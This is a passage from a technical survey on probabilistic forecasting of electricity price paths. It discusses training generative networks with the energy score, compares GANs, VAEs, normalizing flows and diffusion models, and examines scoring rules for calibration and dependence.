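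If the code passes the vote to a standard training routine without a workaround, only the energy score can change the network's weights. The lower weight on that score would make little difference, because the training algorithm, Adam, adjusts for the overall size of the gradient. The added term could then affect only when training stops. The two versions had nearly identical forecast scores, which fits this explanation but also the possibility that the term works and has a small effect.

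A common workaround is to replace each path's vote with softmax weights:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\hat y(j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\hat y(k)/\tau}}.$$

For prices of 50, 52 and 51 euros and $\tau = 1$, the three steps get 9%, 67% and 24% of the vote. These shares change smoothly with the prices, so they have a useful gradient. When $\tau$ is very small, the shares approach the original vote and the gradient disappears again.

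Even a differentiable version of the squared gap could score a wrong ensemble better than a correct one. Suppose the best time to sell has a 40% chance of being step 1, a 30% chance of being step 9 and a 30% chance of being step 10. A correct ensemble votes for step 1 and has an average squared gap of 43.5. An ensemble that votes for step 6 has an average squared gap of only 17.5, although step 6 is never the best time to sell.

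Pacchiardi and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of proper scores is still proper, and strictly proper if at least one of them is. The squared gap is not proper, so this guarantee doesn't apply to the custom loss. The gap is also measured in steps instead of euros, even though selling one step too early can cost more than selling five steps too early.

A better addition would be the revenue lost by selling at the step with the highest *average* simulated price. This term is proper because, when the simulated paths follow the true distribution, that step has the highest expected revenue of any selling time fixed in advance. The term still needs smoothing before a network can train on it, which makes it only approximately proper.

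### Practical choices

**Number of random inputs.** Janke and Steinke use 34 random numbers to generate 24 prices, the weather model uses 10 for up to 20 stations, and Chen and colleagues use 100 for ten prices. If a linear generator has fewer random numbers than time steps, some combinations of prices never vary, as with a copula estimated from too few days. Extra random numbers are less of a problem because the network can learn to ignore them. The weather study's results were not very sensitive to the number used.

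The published models use between 10 and 50 paths per training example. More paths make each gradient estimate less noisy, but the number of pairs of paths grows from 45 with 10 paths to 1,225 with 50. Extra paths don't add market data, because each example still has only one observed outcome.

**Number of networks.** Networks trained from different starting weights can give noticeably different forecasts. In the weather study, training more networks generally helped more than drawing more paths from each one. Enlarging the final ensemble from 50 to 200 forecasts also improved the scores, but further increases had little effect.

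Pooling networks widens the ensemble. If each network's forecast has a standard deviation of 5 euros and the networks' means have a standard deviation of 2 euros, the pooled forecast has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25+4}$, or about 5.4 euros. This can correct forecasts that are slightly too narrow, but it makes well-calibrated ones too wide. The forecaster should therefore check the calibration of the pooled ensemble as well as that of the individual networks.

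**Fixed or rolling training.** Chen and colleagues trained their model once, on data up to March 2019, and used it for the next 200 days. In early experiments, training on a moving window did not improve the forecasts and sometimes made them worse. But the training data contain no prices like those of the energy crisis, so the network's behaviour on such inputs would be unpredictable. Since training takes only minutes, a forecaster can retrain regularly and compare the old and new networks on recent days.

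### Warning signs

The main danger is an ensemble that is too narrow. The spread term prevents this only if the network can't memorise its training data. A large enough network could learn the observed path for each training example and return it whatever the random numbers are. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, a lower loss than the true distribution can achieve, but the ensemble would be useless on a new day.

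Validation data can reveal memorisation if they are sufficiently separate from the training data. Choosing validation examples at random is risky because neighbouring examples share most of their week of price history, so a network that has memorised one hour may also do well on the next. A continuous block of later days, starting at least a week after the training data end, is a stricter test.

A simple check is to compare, on new data, the two distances in the loss. If the forecast distribution is right, the observed path is like one more draw from the ensemble, so its average distance to the generated paths should equal the average distance between pairs of them. If the distance between pairs is much smaller, the ensemble is too narrow or its centre is in the wrong place. An ensemble can pass this check and still be wrong, as the third one in the first table does.

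The early steps of a path need a separate check. If a generated path is wrong by 1 euro at the first step, by 10 euros at the last and nowhere else, its distance from the observed path is $\sqrt{1+100}$, or about 10.05. Correcting the first step reduces this only to 10, so training gives that error little weight. This may be why Chen and colleagues' model produced a wider range of errors than the LASSO methods at the first step but a slightly narrower one at the last. Adding each step's CRPS, divided by the typical error at that step, to the loss would give early prices more influence and keep the loss strictly proper.

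### Other scores for training

Pacchiardi and colleagues compared several scores on global weather maps, forecasting three days ahead. The calibration error, which measures the gap between the stated and actual coverage of forecast intervals, was 0.086 with the energy score alone and 0.090 when they added the variogram score. Adding energy scores for small patches of the map reduced it to 0.055.

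For price paths, the equivalent of a patch would be a short run of neighbouring time steps. Scoring these runs might help a network learn local patterns, such as a spike that quickly reverses. But Pacchiardi and colleagues forecast one point in time rather than a sequence in their experiments, and they leave scores for consistency over time to future work.

*Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) addresses this problem by training weather networks on forecasts of several steps. Its score compares paths through their *signatures*, lists of numbers that describe a path's shape and the order of its movements. The energy score ignores this order, so it stays the same if the time steps of every generated and observed path are rearranged in the same way. A score that accounts for order could suit price paths well, but it still needs to be tested on electricity prices.

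## Adversarial networks, normalizing flows and diffusion models

A network can also learn to generate price paths without the energy score. An adversarial network learns from a second network that compares its paths with real ones. A normalizing flow learns by making the observed paths as probable as possible. A diffusion model learns by removing noise that the forecaster has added to the observed paths.

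### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns market data $x$ and random numbers $z$ into a path, like the networks in the previous section. The discriminator $D$ receives a path with its market data and estimates the probability that the path is real. Training aims to solve

$$\min_G\max_D\; E[\log D(y,x)] + E[\log(1-D(G(x,z),x))].$$

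Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator, so that it gives real paths high probabilities and generated paths low ones, and adjusting the generator, so that its paths receive higher probabilities. After training, the forecaster needs only the generator, which produces a path in a single pass.

If the discriminator receives equal numbers of real and generated paths, and one kind of path is three times as common among the generated ones, the best discriminator gives such a path a 25% chance of being real. The generator can then improve by producing fewer of them. Once every kind of path is equally common in both groups, the best discriminator gives every path a 50% chance, and neither network can improve.

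Training often fails to reach this point. If the real price is always 50 euros and the generator always returns 40, a discriminator can separate the two perfectly. It still can if the generator moves to 41, so the generator gets almost no signal about which way to go. The Wasserstein GAN replaces the probability with a score $f$ that can change by at most one point per euro, and measures the largest possible gap between the average scores of real and generated paths:

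$$W = \max_f\; E[f(y)] - E[f(G(x,z))].$$

In the example, this gap is 10 when the generator returns 40 and 9 when it returns 41, so the generator receives feedback when its output improves. *Scenarios modelling for forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* uses the Wasserstein distance in a GAN for Australian prices and limits the size of the network's weights to keep training stable.

GANs can also lose variety, which is called mode collapse. Suppose real prices are 40 or 60 with equal probability, but the generator returns only 60. The discriminator learns to give 60 a low probability of being real, the generator switches to 40, and the cycle can continue without the generator ever producing both. The energy score has a spread term that discourages this, but the basic GAN loss does not. Mode collapse is harder to detect in forecasting because each day's market data come with only one real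 path, so a generator that returns the same plausible path for a given day, whatever its random inputs, may look convincing.

Walter and Wagner (2024), in *Probabilistic simulation of electricity price scenarios using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, generate the 24 hourly prices of the EPEX day-ahead auction. Their network takes point forecasts of the prices and data on generation and load as inputs. It combines convolutions, which detect local patterns, with a recurrent network that processes the day forward and backward. The data cover three years between 2020 and 2023. In 10,000 simulations of a test period, the CRPS was 50% lower than that of DeepAR, a recurrent network that predicts a distribution for one step at a time. The simulated prices also moved in the right direction when wind and solar output changed.

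The large improvement in CRPS does not show whether the model captures the dependence between hours, which is the main reason to generate whole days. Part of the improvement may also come from the point forecasts, if DeepAR did not receive them. Historical simulation with the same point forecasts would be a stricter benchmark.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) avoids the contest between two networks. Its encoder compresses an observed path into a distribution over a few hidden numbers $z$, and its decoder turns those numbers back into a distribution over paths. Training maximizes

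$$E_{q(z\mid y,x)}[\log p(y\mid z,x)] - \text{KL}\big(q(z\mid y,x)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the hidden numbers close to a standard normal distribution, so the forecaster can draw new ones from it and decode them. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the observed path.

The forecaster must choose the form of the decoder's distribution, which is often normal with independent errors. A common mistake is to use only the decoder's average path without adding these errors, which makes the ensemble too smooth and too narrow.

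### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow transforms normal random numbers into prices with a function $T$ that it can also run backwards. For a single price $y = T(z)$, the density is

$$p(y) = \phi\big(T^{-1}(y)\big)\left|\frac{dT^{-1}(y)}{dy}\right|,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The last factor accounts for stretching. When $T$ stretches a short interval of $z$ over a wide range of prices, the same probability spreads more thinly.

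For example, the function $T(z) = 50 + 10\sinh(z)$ gives a special case of the Johnson distribution from earlier sections. A price of 80 euros corresponds to $z = 1.82$, where $\phi(z)$ is 0.076. At that point, $T$ stretches each unit of $z$ over 31.6 euros, so the density is 0.076/31.6, or 0.0024 per euro. This is more than five times the density of 0.0004 that the linear function $50 + 10z$ would give at the same price.

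Training applies the inverse of $T$ to observed prices and adjusts $T$ to maximize their log-density. The stretching factor prevents a trivial solution in which every price maps to $z = 0$, the most probable value, because the slope of that map would be zero, making the log-density minus infinity.

For a whole path, the stretching factor becomes the determinant of a matrix of derivatives, which is expensive to calculate for an arbitrary network. A popular design called RealNVP avoids this by splitting the numbers into two groups, $a$ and $b$, in each layer:

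$$y_a = z_a, \qquad y_b = z_b\odot e^{s(z_a,x)} + t(z_a,x).$$

Neural networks calculate the scale $s$ and the shift $t$. Inverting the layer only requires subtracting $t$ and dividing by $e^s$, and the log-determinant is the sum of the entries of $s$. Further layers switch the groups so that the flow transforms every price. If $s = 0.5|z_a|$, for instance, the standard deviation of $y_b$ is 1 when $z_a = 0$ and 2.7 when $z_a = 2$. A flow can therefore link the sizes of price changes without linking their directions, which a Gaussian copula can't do.

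Energy forecasters first applied normalizing flows to wind, solar and load. Dumas (2021) compared flows with GANs and VAEs on such data and found them competitive with both.

*Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasting of Intraday Electricity Prices using Normalizing Flows* (Cramer, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) applies a flow to the German intraday market. Its paths run across delivery periods rather than trading time, and each consists of the ID3 prices for the four quarter-hours of one delivery hour, minus the hour's day-ahead price. These differences follow a regular pattern. When solar output rises during a morning hour, supply is short in the first quarter-hour and plentiful in the last, so the price falls within the hour. The correlation was 0.74 to 0.83 between neighbouring quarter-hours, but only 0.09 between the first and last.

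The flow was trained on data from January 2018 to June 2019 and generated 100 samples for each of the 744 hours of July 2019. It had the lowest, and therefore best, energy and variogram scores. Drawing past days at random for the same hour did worse, as did a neural network that predicted a multivariate normal distribution. A Gaussian copula with quantile regression did worst because it greatly exaggerated the tails. A longer test, up to December 2019, gave the same ranking.

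The flow's intervals were somewhat too wide. Its 50% interval contained 59.4% of prices, and its 90% interval contained 93.5%. The normal distribution's coverage was closer to the nominal levels, at 54.9% and 90.2%, although its scores were worse.

The inputs include errors in wind, solar and load forecasts, which Cramer and colleagues use as a substitute for unpublished hour-ahead forecasts. A trader would not know these errors until later. This makes the results only slightly less useful for trading, because the flow did almost as well with just the previous hour's price differences and the changes in the day-ahead price.

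Those price differences cause a bigger problem because they become known so late. The ID3 of the previous hour's last quarter-hour becomes final only 15 minutes before that of the target hour's first quarter-hour. By then, much of the trading that the forecast covers has already taken place. Cramer and colleagues conclude that with a lead time of several hours, the flow loses its advantage over drawing past days.

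*Multivariate Scenario Generation of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices using Normalizing Flows* (2023) extends the method to whole days and retrains the flow regularly as the market changes. Flows did poorly in a later test on German day-ahead prices. Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, trained models on prices up to the end of 2022 and tested them on 2024. The best flow had a CRPS of 24.23, compared with 16.57 for a neural point forecast with quantile regression and 13.63 for ChronosX, a model pretrained on many kinds of time series and then trained further on German prices.

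Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large. This flow was trained on the energy score because early experiments gave better calibration that way, so the result doesn't show that maximizing likelihood works badly. The CRPS also leaves out dependence between hours, which quantile regression doesn't model at all.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. (The "polynomial diffusion" model of Van Ham and colleagues is something else, a continuous-time price process with no denoising network.) Let $y_0$ be an observed path, rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one. After $k$ rounds of noise it becomes

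$$y_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,y_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy path, the round $k$ and the market data, and learns to predict the noise by minimizing

$$E\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(y_k,k,x)\rVert^2.$$

To generate a path, the computer starts with pure noise and repeats the following step until $k$ reaches zero:

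$$y_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left(y_k - \frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(y_k,k,x)\right) + \sigma_k\xi.$$

Here $\alpha_k = \bar\alpha_k/\bar\alpha_{k-1}$, and $\sigma_k\xi$ is a small amount of fresh noise, which the last step leaves out.

Removing all the noise at once would not work. Suppose $\bar\alpha_k = 0.64$, so the noisy value is $0.8\,y_0 + 0.6\,\varepsilon$. A noisy value of 0.6 could come from a rescaled price of 1.5 with noise of −1, or from a rescaled price of 0 with noise of +1. The network can only predict the average noise for a value of 0.6, and subtracting that average would give an average price. Removing the noise in small steps moves each path gradually toward one of the possible prices.

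TimeGrad applies this procedure to one time step at a time. A recurrent network condenses past prices into a list of numbers, and a diffusion model uses the list to generate the next price, which becomes an input for the following step. This is step-by-step simulation, as described in an earlier section, but with no fixed formula for the distribution of each change. It is slow, however. With 100 rounds of noise, a path of 72 hourly prices takes 7,200 network evaluations, compared with 100 for a model that generates all 72 prices together.

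*Diffusion-Based Forecasting for Uncertainty-Aware Model Predictive Control* (Zarifis, Kordonis and Maragos, 2025) uses TimeGrad to schedule a battery in New York's day-ahead market. Each day, the program plans three days ahead and carries out the first day of the plan. The table shows total rewards (revenue minus the cost of battery wear) over ten test months between June 2018 and March 2021.

| Price forecast | Total reward |
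|---|---|
| Autoregressive model, the best classical method | 618.0 |
| Median of the TimeGrad paths | 857.8 |
| 100 TimeGrad paths | 869.6 |
| Actual prices for the next three days | 889.3 |

(One table in the paper gives 749.9 for the median version, but its monthly figures add up to 857.8.)

Using all 100 paths raised the reward by 1.4%, most likely because it replaced the median with the mean. As the formulas are written, the battery follows the same schedule in every path, so only the average price in each hour matters, and the dependence between hours probably did not contribute to the gain. The "actual prices" row is not an upper limit. TimeGrad's median beat it in two of the ten months, because a plan that is optimal for three days can leave the battery in a poor state for the fourth.

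Other models generate the whole horizon at once. *Arbitrage-Aware Probabilistic Multi-Step Forecasting of Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026) uses the last 21 trading days to generate 30 days of asset returns and option-implied volatilities together. An autoencoder compresses each day's volatilities so the diffusion model has fewer numbers to generate. *Parametric and Generative Forecasts of EPEX Day-Ahead Energy Market Curves* (2026) generates the auction's supply and demand curves instead of its prices. This is useful for a storage operator that is large enough to move the price and so can't treat a price path as given.

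Flow matching is closely related to diffusion but needs fewer steps. It draws a straight line from noise $z$ to an observed path $y$ and trains a network to predict the line's direction, $y - z$, from any point $(1-t)z + ty$ along it. The model then generates a path by starting at a random $z$ and following the predicted directions. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model on many kinds of time series, then trains a faster version that generates a path in one or two network evaluations, compared with 32 to 50 for earlier models of this type. Using so few evaluations also makes it practical to train the model further on the CRPS of its own forecasts.

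### Comparing the families

| | GAN | VAE | Normalizing flow | Diffusion and flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network evaluations per path | One | One | One with RealNVP; one per time step in some other designs | Tens to hundreds; one or two after extra training |
| Probability of a given path | Not available | Lower bound | Exact | Lower bound, or a costly numerical calculation |
| Where market data enter | Generator and discriminator | Encoder and decoder | Scale and shift functions | Denoising or direction network |
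| Typical failure | Unstable training, too little variety | Paths too smooth | Distorted tails, trouble with repeated prices | Slow sampling |

Because flows give exact probabilities, a forecaster can compare them by the log-density they assign to new data, and can spot days that are almost impossible under a given flow. But a flow assumes continuous prices. If many five-minute changes are exactly zero because nobody traded, training can raise the flow's score without limit by concentrating density at zero. To avoid this, the forecaster can model the probability of a trade separately, as Narajewski and Ziel do, or add a little random noise to the data.

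All four families have many parameters to learn from a limited number of days. Cramer and colleagues had about 13,000 training examples, each with only four prices, and used very small networks. Lettner and colleagues had 1,553 days of 24 prices. Starting a new 24-hour window at every hour gave them about 37,000 examples, but most overlapped. When they first trained the models on 14 neighbouring price zones, adding 30 days of German prices improved the flow markedly but hardly changed ChronosX or the quantile regression method, which suggests that the flow needed more local data than the other two.

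### Plausible histories and forecasts for today

A generator can produce realistic price histories and still forecast poorly. Suppose prices average 30 euros on windy days and 70 on calm ones, and half of all days are windy. A generator of histories should produce both kinds of day equally often, but if it is used to forecast a windy day, half of its paths will be far too high. The architecture doesn't determine which task a model performs. *Diffusion Models in Finance* (2026), a survey, distinguishes forecasting from market simulation by purpose, since both can use the same conditional model.

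Forecasters can test whether a model uses its inputs by scoring its ensembles on new days, then swapping the inputs between days and scoring the ensembles it generates from them. If the scores barely get worse, the model has learned little more than what price histories typically look like.

Methods can also rank differently on the two tasks. Weill and Dumas simulated hourly updates to wind forecasts at five French substations, without weather inputs. A copula had a slightly better energy score than three neural models, at 4.284 against 4.295 to 4.321, and the best variogram score. But it did worse on a measure of how closely generated and real series resemble each other, scoring 809 against 48 to 110 for the neural models (lower is better). This measure also has a weakness, because a generator that copied every historical series would get a perfect score of zero.

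Boursin, Remlinger and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Generators on Commodity Markets*, tested four generators on three-month futures for electricity, gas, oil and coal in 2020. Each produced 30-day sequences for all four commodities:

- **TSGAN** is a GAN that works on a compressed version of the series.
- **COTGAN** is a GAN with a Wasserstein-type distance that respects the order of time.
- **SIGGAN** compares path signatures and, despite its name, trains no discriminator.
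- **CEGEN** simulates one step at a time with a learned trend and volatility, also without a discriminator.

The benchmark was geometric Brownian motion (GBM), the standard model with normally distributed returns and constant volatility. Before training, the researchers capped large daily price changes and moved the excess to the next day, which removed many of the jumps that make commodity prices hard to model.

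No generator was best on every statistic. CEGEN matched the covariances between commodities most closely but made some prices too variable from day to day, while COTGAN's paths were too smooth.

The researchers then used each generator's paths to train a neural network to hedge options by trading futures every day, so that the gains offset what the seller of the option must pay. They applied the resulting trading rules to real prices. The table shows the average squared hedging error.

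| Option | No hedge | GBM | CEGEN | TSGAN | COTGAN | SIGGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, hedged with gas | 4.91 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.310 | 0.025 |
| Gas, hedged with coal | 4.91 | 2.64 | 2.07 | 3.99 | 6.61 | 2.33 |
| Coal–gas price difference | 19.4 | 3.70 | 0.30 | 8.35 | 2.00 | 13.7 |

CEGEN was the most reliable. Hedging gas with coal using COTGAN's paths was worse than not hedging, even though COTGAN had the second-best covariances. A good covariance score doesn't guarantee a good hedge because the score compares price levels, whereas a hedge depends on how daily changes move together.

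The test has serious limits. The 211 real sequences overlap, cover only about eight separate 30-day periods and come from the same year as the training data, so the test measures how well a generator reproduces 2020, not how well it forecasts. The Black-Scholes formula also had a lower error than every neural hedge on the single-commodity options. For gas, its error was 0.010, compared with the GBM result of 0.142. Boursin and colleagues attribute this gap, which is far larger than the differences between the three best generators, to the hedging network itself.

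The correlations published for the GBM benchmark are also inconsistent. They are 0.78 between electricity and gas, 0.82 between gas and coal, and zero between electricity and coal, but the first two require the third to be at least 0.28. Unless this is a misprint, the GBM results for options that involve two commodities are hard to interpret.

### Order-book forecasts without joint paths

Some models forecast a "trajectory" without generating paths. *OrderFusion+* (Yu and Bunn, 2026) predicts prices for German 15-minute products from order-book data. Its inputs are the prices and volumes of buy and sell orders over the previous three hours, for the target product and up to 12 neighbouring ones. The network relates buy orders to sell orders and selects how much history and how many neighbours to use.

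OrderFusion+ returns the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for each side of the market and each 15-minute subperiod. The training loss scores each quantile separately, so the model contains no information about how prices at different steps depend on each other. With 12 steps, the chance that the price stays below the 90% quantile throughout is 28% if the steps are independent, but it could be anything from zero to 90% if they are dependent.

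In tests on 2024 data, OrderFusion+ had the lowest average quantile loss, at 10.62, compared with 11.72 for the next-best model. A simple benchmark that repeated the average price of the last 30 minutes and added recent errors scored 12.07, and none of four pretrained general-purpose models was significantly better than this benchmark. The selected version of OrderFusion+ used a 30-minute history in 63% of cases and no neighbouring products in 47%, which is consistent with most of the useful information already being in the latest prices.

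A forecaster could turn these quantiles into paths with a copula, but the model would need retraining with more than three quantiles, because three leave the outer 20% of the distribution undefined. The copula would also have to link 12 steps on both sides of the market, which means 276 correlations.

Adding dependence to quantile forecasts afterwards can work well. Yao and colleagues compared PathFM with quantile models on 94 forecasting tasks from many fields, using scores for whole paths. PathFM had an average skill of 0.5458 (higher is better). TimesFM-3, a pretrained Google model that predicts only quantiles, reached 0.5446 after they added a simple dependence structure. They tried several structures for each quantile model and reported the best, which slightly favours TimesFM-3.

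## Checking calibration, dependence and realism

An ensemble needs testing on days not used to build it. It helps to check each time step alone first, then whole paths, then features such as jumps. If the marginals are wrong, many tests of dependence will also fail, and the forecaster won't know which part of the model to repair.

### Each time step alone

For an ensemble, the PIT value of an observed price is the share of paths at or below it. A histogram of these values over many test days should be flat. If the ensemble is too narrow, observed prices fall too often in its tails, and the histogram is U-shaped. If the ensemble is too wide, the values pile up in the middle. A histogram that rises towards 1 means the forecasts are too low.

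Some unevenness is normal. With 200 test days and ten bars, each bar should contain 20 values on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a bar with 14 or 27 isn't alarming.

Interval coverage is a numerical version of the same check, since a 90% interval should contain about 90% of the observed prices. Testing several intervals is worthwhile. Narajewski and Ziel's naive ensemble did well on the 50% and 90% intervals, but 1.65% of prices fell outside its 99% interval instead of the expected 1%.

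Average coverage can also hide errors that cancel out. If a 90% interval contains 99% of prices on calm days and 81% on an equal number of windy days, its overall coverage is still 90%. The forecaster should therefore repeat the check separately for different hours, seasons and weather conditions.

Good calibration doesn't make a forecast informative. Someone who issues the same long-run price distribution every day may be well calibrated but ignores everything known about tomorrow. The CRPS measures calibration and precision together:

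$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2dz = E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution $F$. The result is in euros, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. If an ensemble has one path at 0 and one at 10 and the price turns out to be 10, the average distance to the outcome is 5. The average distance over all four ordered pairs of paths (including each path with itself) is also 5, so the CRPS is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

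CRPS figures from different papers may not be comparable. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss (the penalty that quantile regression minimises) over all percentiles. Narajewski and Ziel report the average without doubling it, so their best score of 1.144 corresponds to about 2.29 on the usual scale.

Comparing a paper's CRPS with the mean absolute error of its median forecast can show which scale the paper uses. If the forecast distribution is right, the usual CRPS lies between half of that error and all of it. Narajewski and Ziel's CRPS is only 37% of the error. The CRPS figures from Puć and Janczura, quoted earlier, are about 40% of the error they report for the median, which suggests that they also use the smaller scale, provided that the error is a mean absolute error. The choice of scale doesn't affect comparisons within either paper.

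### Three scores for whole paths

Scores for single time steps can't distinguish ensembles that differ only in dependence, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) points out. Suppose the observed path is (10, 10). Ensemble A consists of the paths (0, 0) and (10, 10), and ensemble B of (0, 10) and (10, 0). At each step, both ensembles have one price at 0 and one at 10, so both have a CRPS of 2.5, even though a high first price is followed by a high second price in A and by a low one in B.

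**The energy score** replaces the distances in the CRPS with distances between whole paths:

$$\text{ES}=\frac1M\sum_{m}\lVert\hat y^{(m)}-y\rVert-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{n}\lVert\hat y^{(m)}-\hat y^{(n)}\rVert.$$

In ensemble A, one path matches the outcome and the other is 14.14 away, so the average distance is 7.07. In ensemble B, both paths are 10 away. The spread term is 3.54 for both ensembles, so the energy score is 3.54 for A and 6.46 for B.

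**The variogram score** compares the observed and predicted differences between pairs of time steps:

$$\text{VS}_p=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}w_{ij}\Big(|y(i)-y(j)|^p-\frac1M\sum_m|\hat y^{(m)}(i)-\hat y^{(m)}(j)|^p\Big)^2.$$

With order $p=1$ and all weights equal to 1, ensemble A scores 0 because the two prices are equal in both of its paths and in the outcome. Ensemble B scores 200. Its predicted difference is 10 and the observed difference is 0, and the squared gap of 100 counts twice, once for each ordering of the pair.

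| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS at each step | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Energy score | 3.54 | 6.46 |
| Energy score with small-sample correction | 0 | 2.93 |
| Variogram score of order 1 | 0 | 200 |

As in network training, the correction leaves out each path's zero distance from itself, which makes the spread term 7.07 here. For a well-calibrated forecast, the uncorrected score is too high by a fraction of about $1/M$, or 10% with ten paths and 0.1% with 1,000. The correction matters when comparing ensembles of different sizes. The uncorrected score is better if a scheduling program will use exactly those ten paths, because it measures the quality of the ensemble the program receives.

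**The Dawid-Sebastiani score** uses only the ensemble's mean path $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\text{DSS}=\log\det\Sigma+(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu).$$

The score requires more paths than time steps, because otherwise the covariance matrix has no inverse. Ensembles A and B each have only two paths and two steps, so the score can't be computed for them. Even with enough paths, the score can be extreme if some combination of prices hardly varies in the ensemble. Suppose two prices each have a standard deviation of 1 and their true correlation is 0.9. The expected score is 0.3 for a forecast with the right correlation, 2.0 for one with no correlation and 7.0 for one with a correlation of 0.99.

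All three scores are proper, meaning no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Only the energy score is strictly proper, so the other two can give a wrong forecast the same expected score as the right one. The Dawid-Sebastiani score can't distinguish ensembles that have the same means and covariances but different tails.

The variogram score does not detect an error that is the same at every step, so adding 20 euros to every path leaves it unchanged. It also does not detect the direction of price changes. If the price rises from 40 to 60 euros and every simulated path falls from 60 to 40, the score is zero, its best possible value, although a seller who relied on these paths would sell at 40 instead of 60. The score should therefore be reported only alongside the CRPS.

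The choice of order $p$ matters for prices with large jumps. The variogram score is proper only if the moments of order $2p$ are finite, which for $p=2$ means the fourth moment. Narajewski and Ziel suspect that the fourth moment of five-minute price changes in the German market is not finite. Orders 0.5 and 1 are safer because they require only finite first and second moments, respectively.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare here too. If errors are about the same size at every step, the energy score grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a 31-step path scores about 76% higher than a 10-step path. Narajewski and Ziel, like Chen and colleagues, divide the variogram score by the number of ordered pairs, which would turn the 200 in the table into 50. Narajewski and Ziel's printed formula adds up the simulated differences without dividing by $M$. With 1,000 paths,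 using it as printed would give scores in the millions, so their code presumably divides by $M$.

### Scoring the feature that matters

The forecaster can also reduce each path to a single number, such as its highest price, and apply the CRPS to that number. The score is still proper and is in euros. For the change from the first step to the second in the example, ensemble A predicts 0 twice and has a CRPS of 0, while B predicts +10 and −10 and has a CRPS of 5. Unlike the variogram score, this score takes the direction of the change into account.

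Scoring forecasts of price spikes only on days when a spike occurred would favour a forecaster who predicts one every day. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) develops weighted versions of the energy and variogram scores that avoid this problem. One way is to replace every price below, say, 150 euros with 150, in both the simulated and the observed paths, and then calculate the energy score as usual. Every day still counts, but differences between prices below 150 euros no longer affect the result.

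### Can the energy score detect wrong dependence?

Researchers disagree about how well the energy score detects errors in dependence. Pinson and Tastu argued in 2013 that it is not sensitive enough. For forecasts of two normally distributed variables, they found that even the worst mistake, treating perfect correlation as no correlation, changed the score by only 7%.

Ziel and Berk (2019) revisited that study in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* and reached a different conclusion. A percentage difference in score means little unless it is large compared with its random variation from day to day. When they used a significance test, which accounts for this variation, the energy score did about as well as the alternatives in their simulations.

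Narajewski and Ziel's experiment with independent prices, mentioned in the section on copulas, is relevant to this question. They also rearranged their best model's prices in two other ways, again without changing any marginal.

| Dependence between steps | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid-Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.144 | 15.956 | 9.405 | 53 |
| Independent | 1.144 | 16.925 | 14.350 | 110 |
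| Maximum (same percentile at every step) | 1.144 | 31.625 | 10.274 | 9,300 |
| Minimum (neighbouring steps at opposite percentiles) | 1.144 | 33.263 | 16.918 | 27,205 |

Removing all dependence raised the variogram score by 53% and the energy score by 6%. Pinson and Tastu cited a change of about 6% as evidence that the energy score is insensitive to dependence. But 6% is about twice the best model's 2.9% lead over the naive ensemble, and that lead was statistically significant over 1,173 test days. With a test period this long, the energy score can clearly detect a complete loss of dependence.

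The energy scores in the last two rows look wrong. Prices in a random walk with normal steps are already strongly dependent, so imposing maximum dependence should raise the energy score by only about 3%. The same calculation gives an increase of about 7% for independence, which is close to the table. The score would double if the spread term were almost zero. For large ensembles, Ziel and Berk suggest a shortcut that compares each path only with the next few in the list. If the rearranged paths were in sorted order, each would be nearly identical to the next, and the shortcut would give a spread close to zero. This explanation is a guess, because the published formula compares all pairs, but shuffling the paths before using the shortcut would avoid the problem.

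Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) support critics of the energy score in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*. They fitted eight forecasting models to exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each group. They then treated one model at a time as the truth, simulated 5,000 outcomes from it, and checked whether it got the best score. In their main example, the worst model's energy score was only 25% above the true model's, while the gap was more than 200% for the variogram score of order 0.5 and more than 100% for order 1. With order 2, a wrong model sometimes scored better than the true one, even with 5,000 outcomes.

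Those percentages exaggerate the difference, because the variogram score squares its errors. Doubling every price would double the energy score and quadruple the variogram score of order 1. It is fairer to compare how often each score selects the wrong model. With only 100 outcomes, the energy score did so much more often than the variogram scores of order 0.5 and 1. However, nearly all the models used a fixed correlation structure, typically a Gaussian copula, and differed mostly in their marginals. The experiment is therefore better evidence about detecting wrong models in general than about detecting wrong dependence.

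A more practical problem with the energy score is that differences in the marginals can easily outweigh differences in dependence. Narajewski and Ziel's independent ensemble has unrealistically jagged paths, yet its energy score of 16.925 is slightly better than the 16.999 of a Student-t random walk, whose paths look far more plausible but are too volatile. The random walk has the better variogram score, 11.218 against 14.350.

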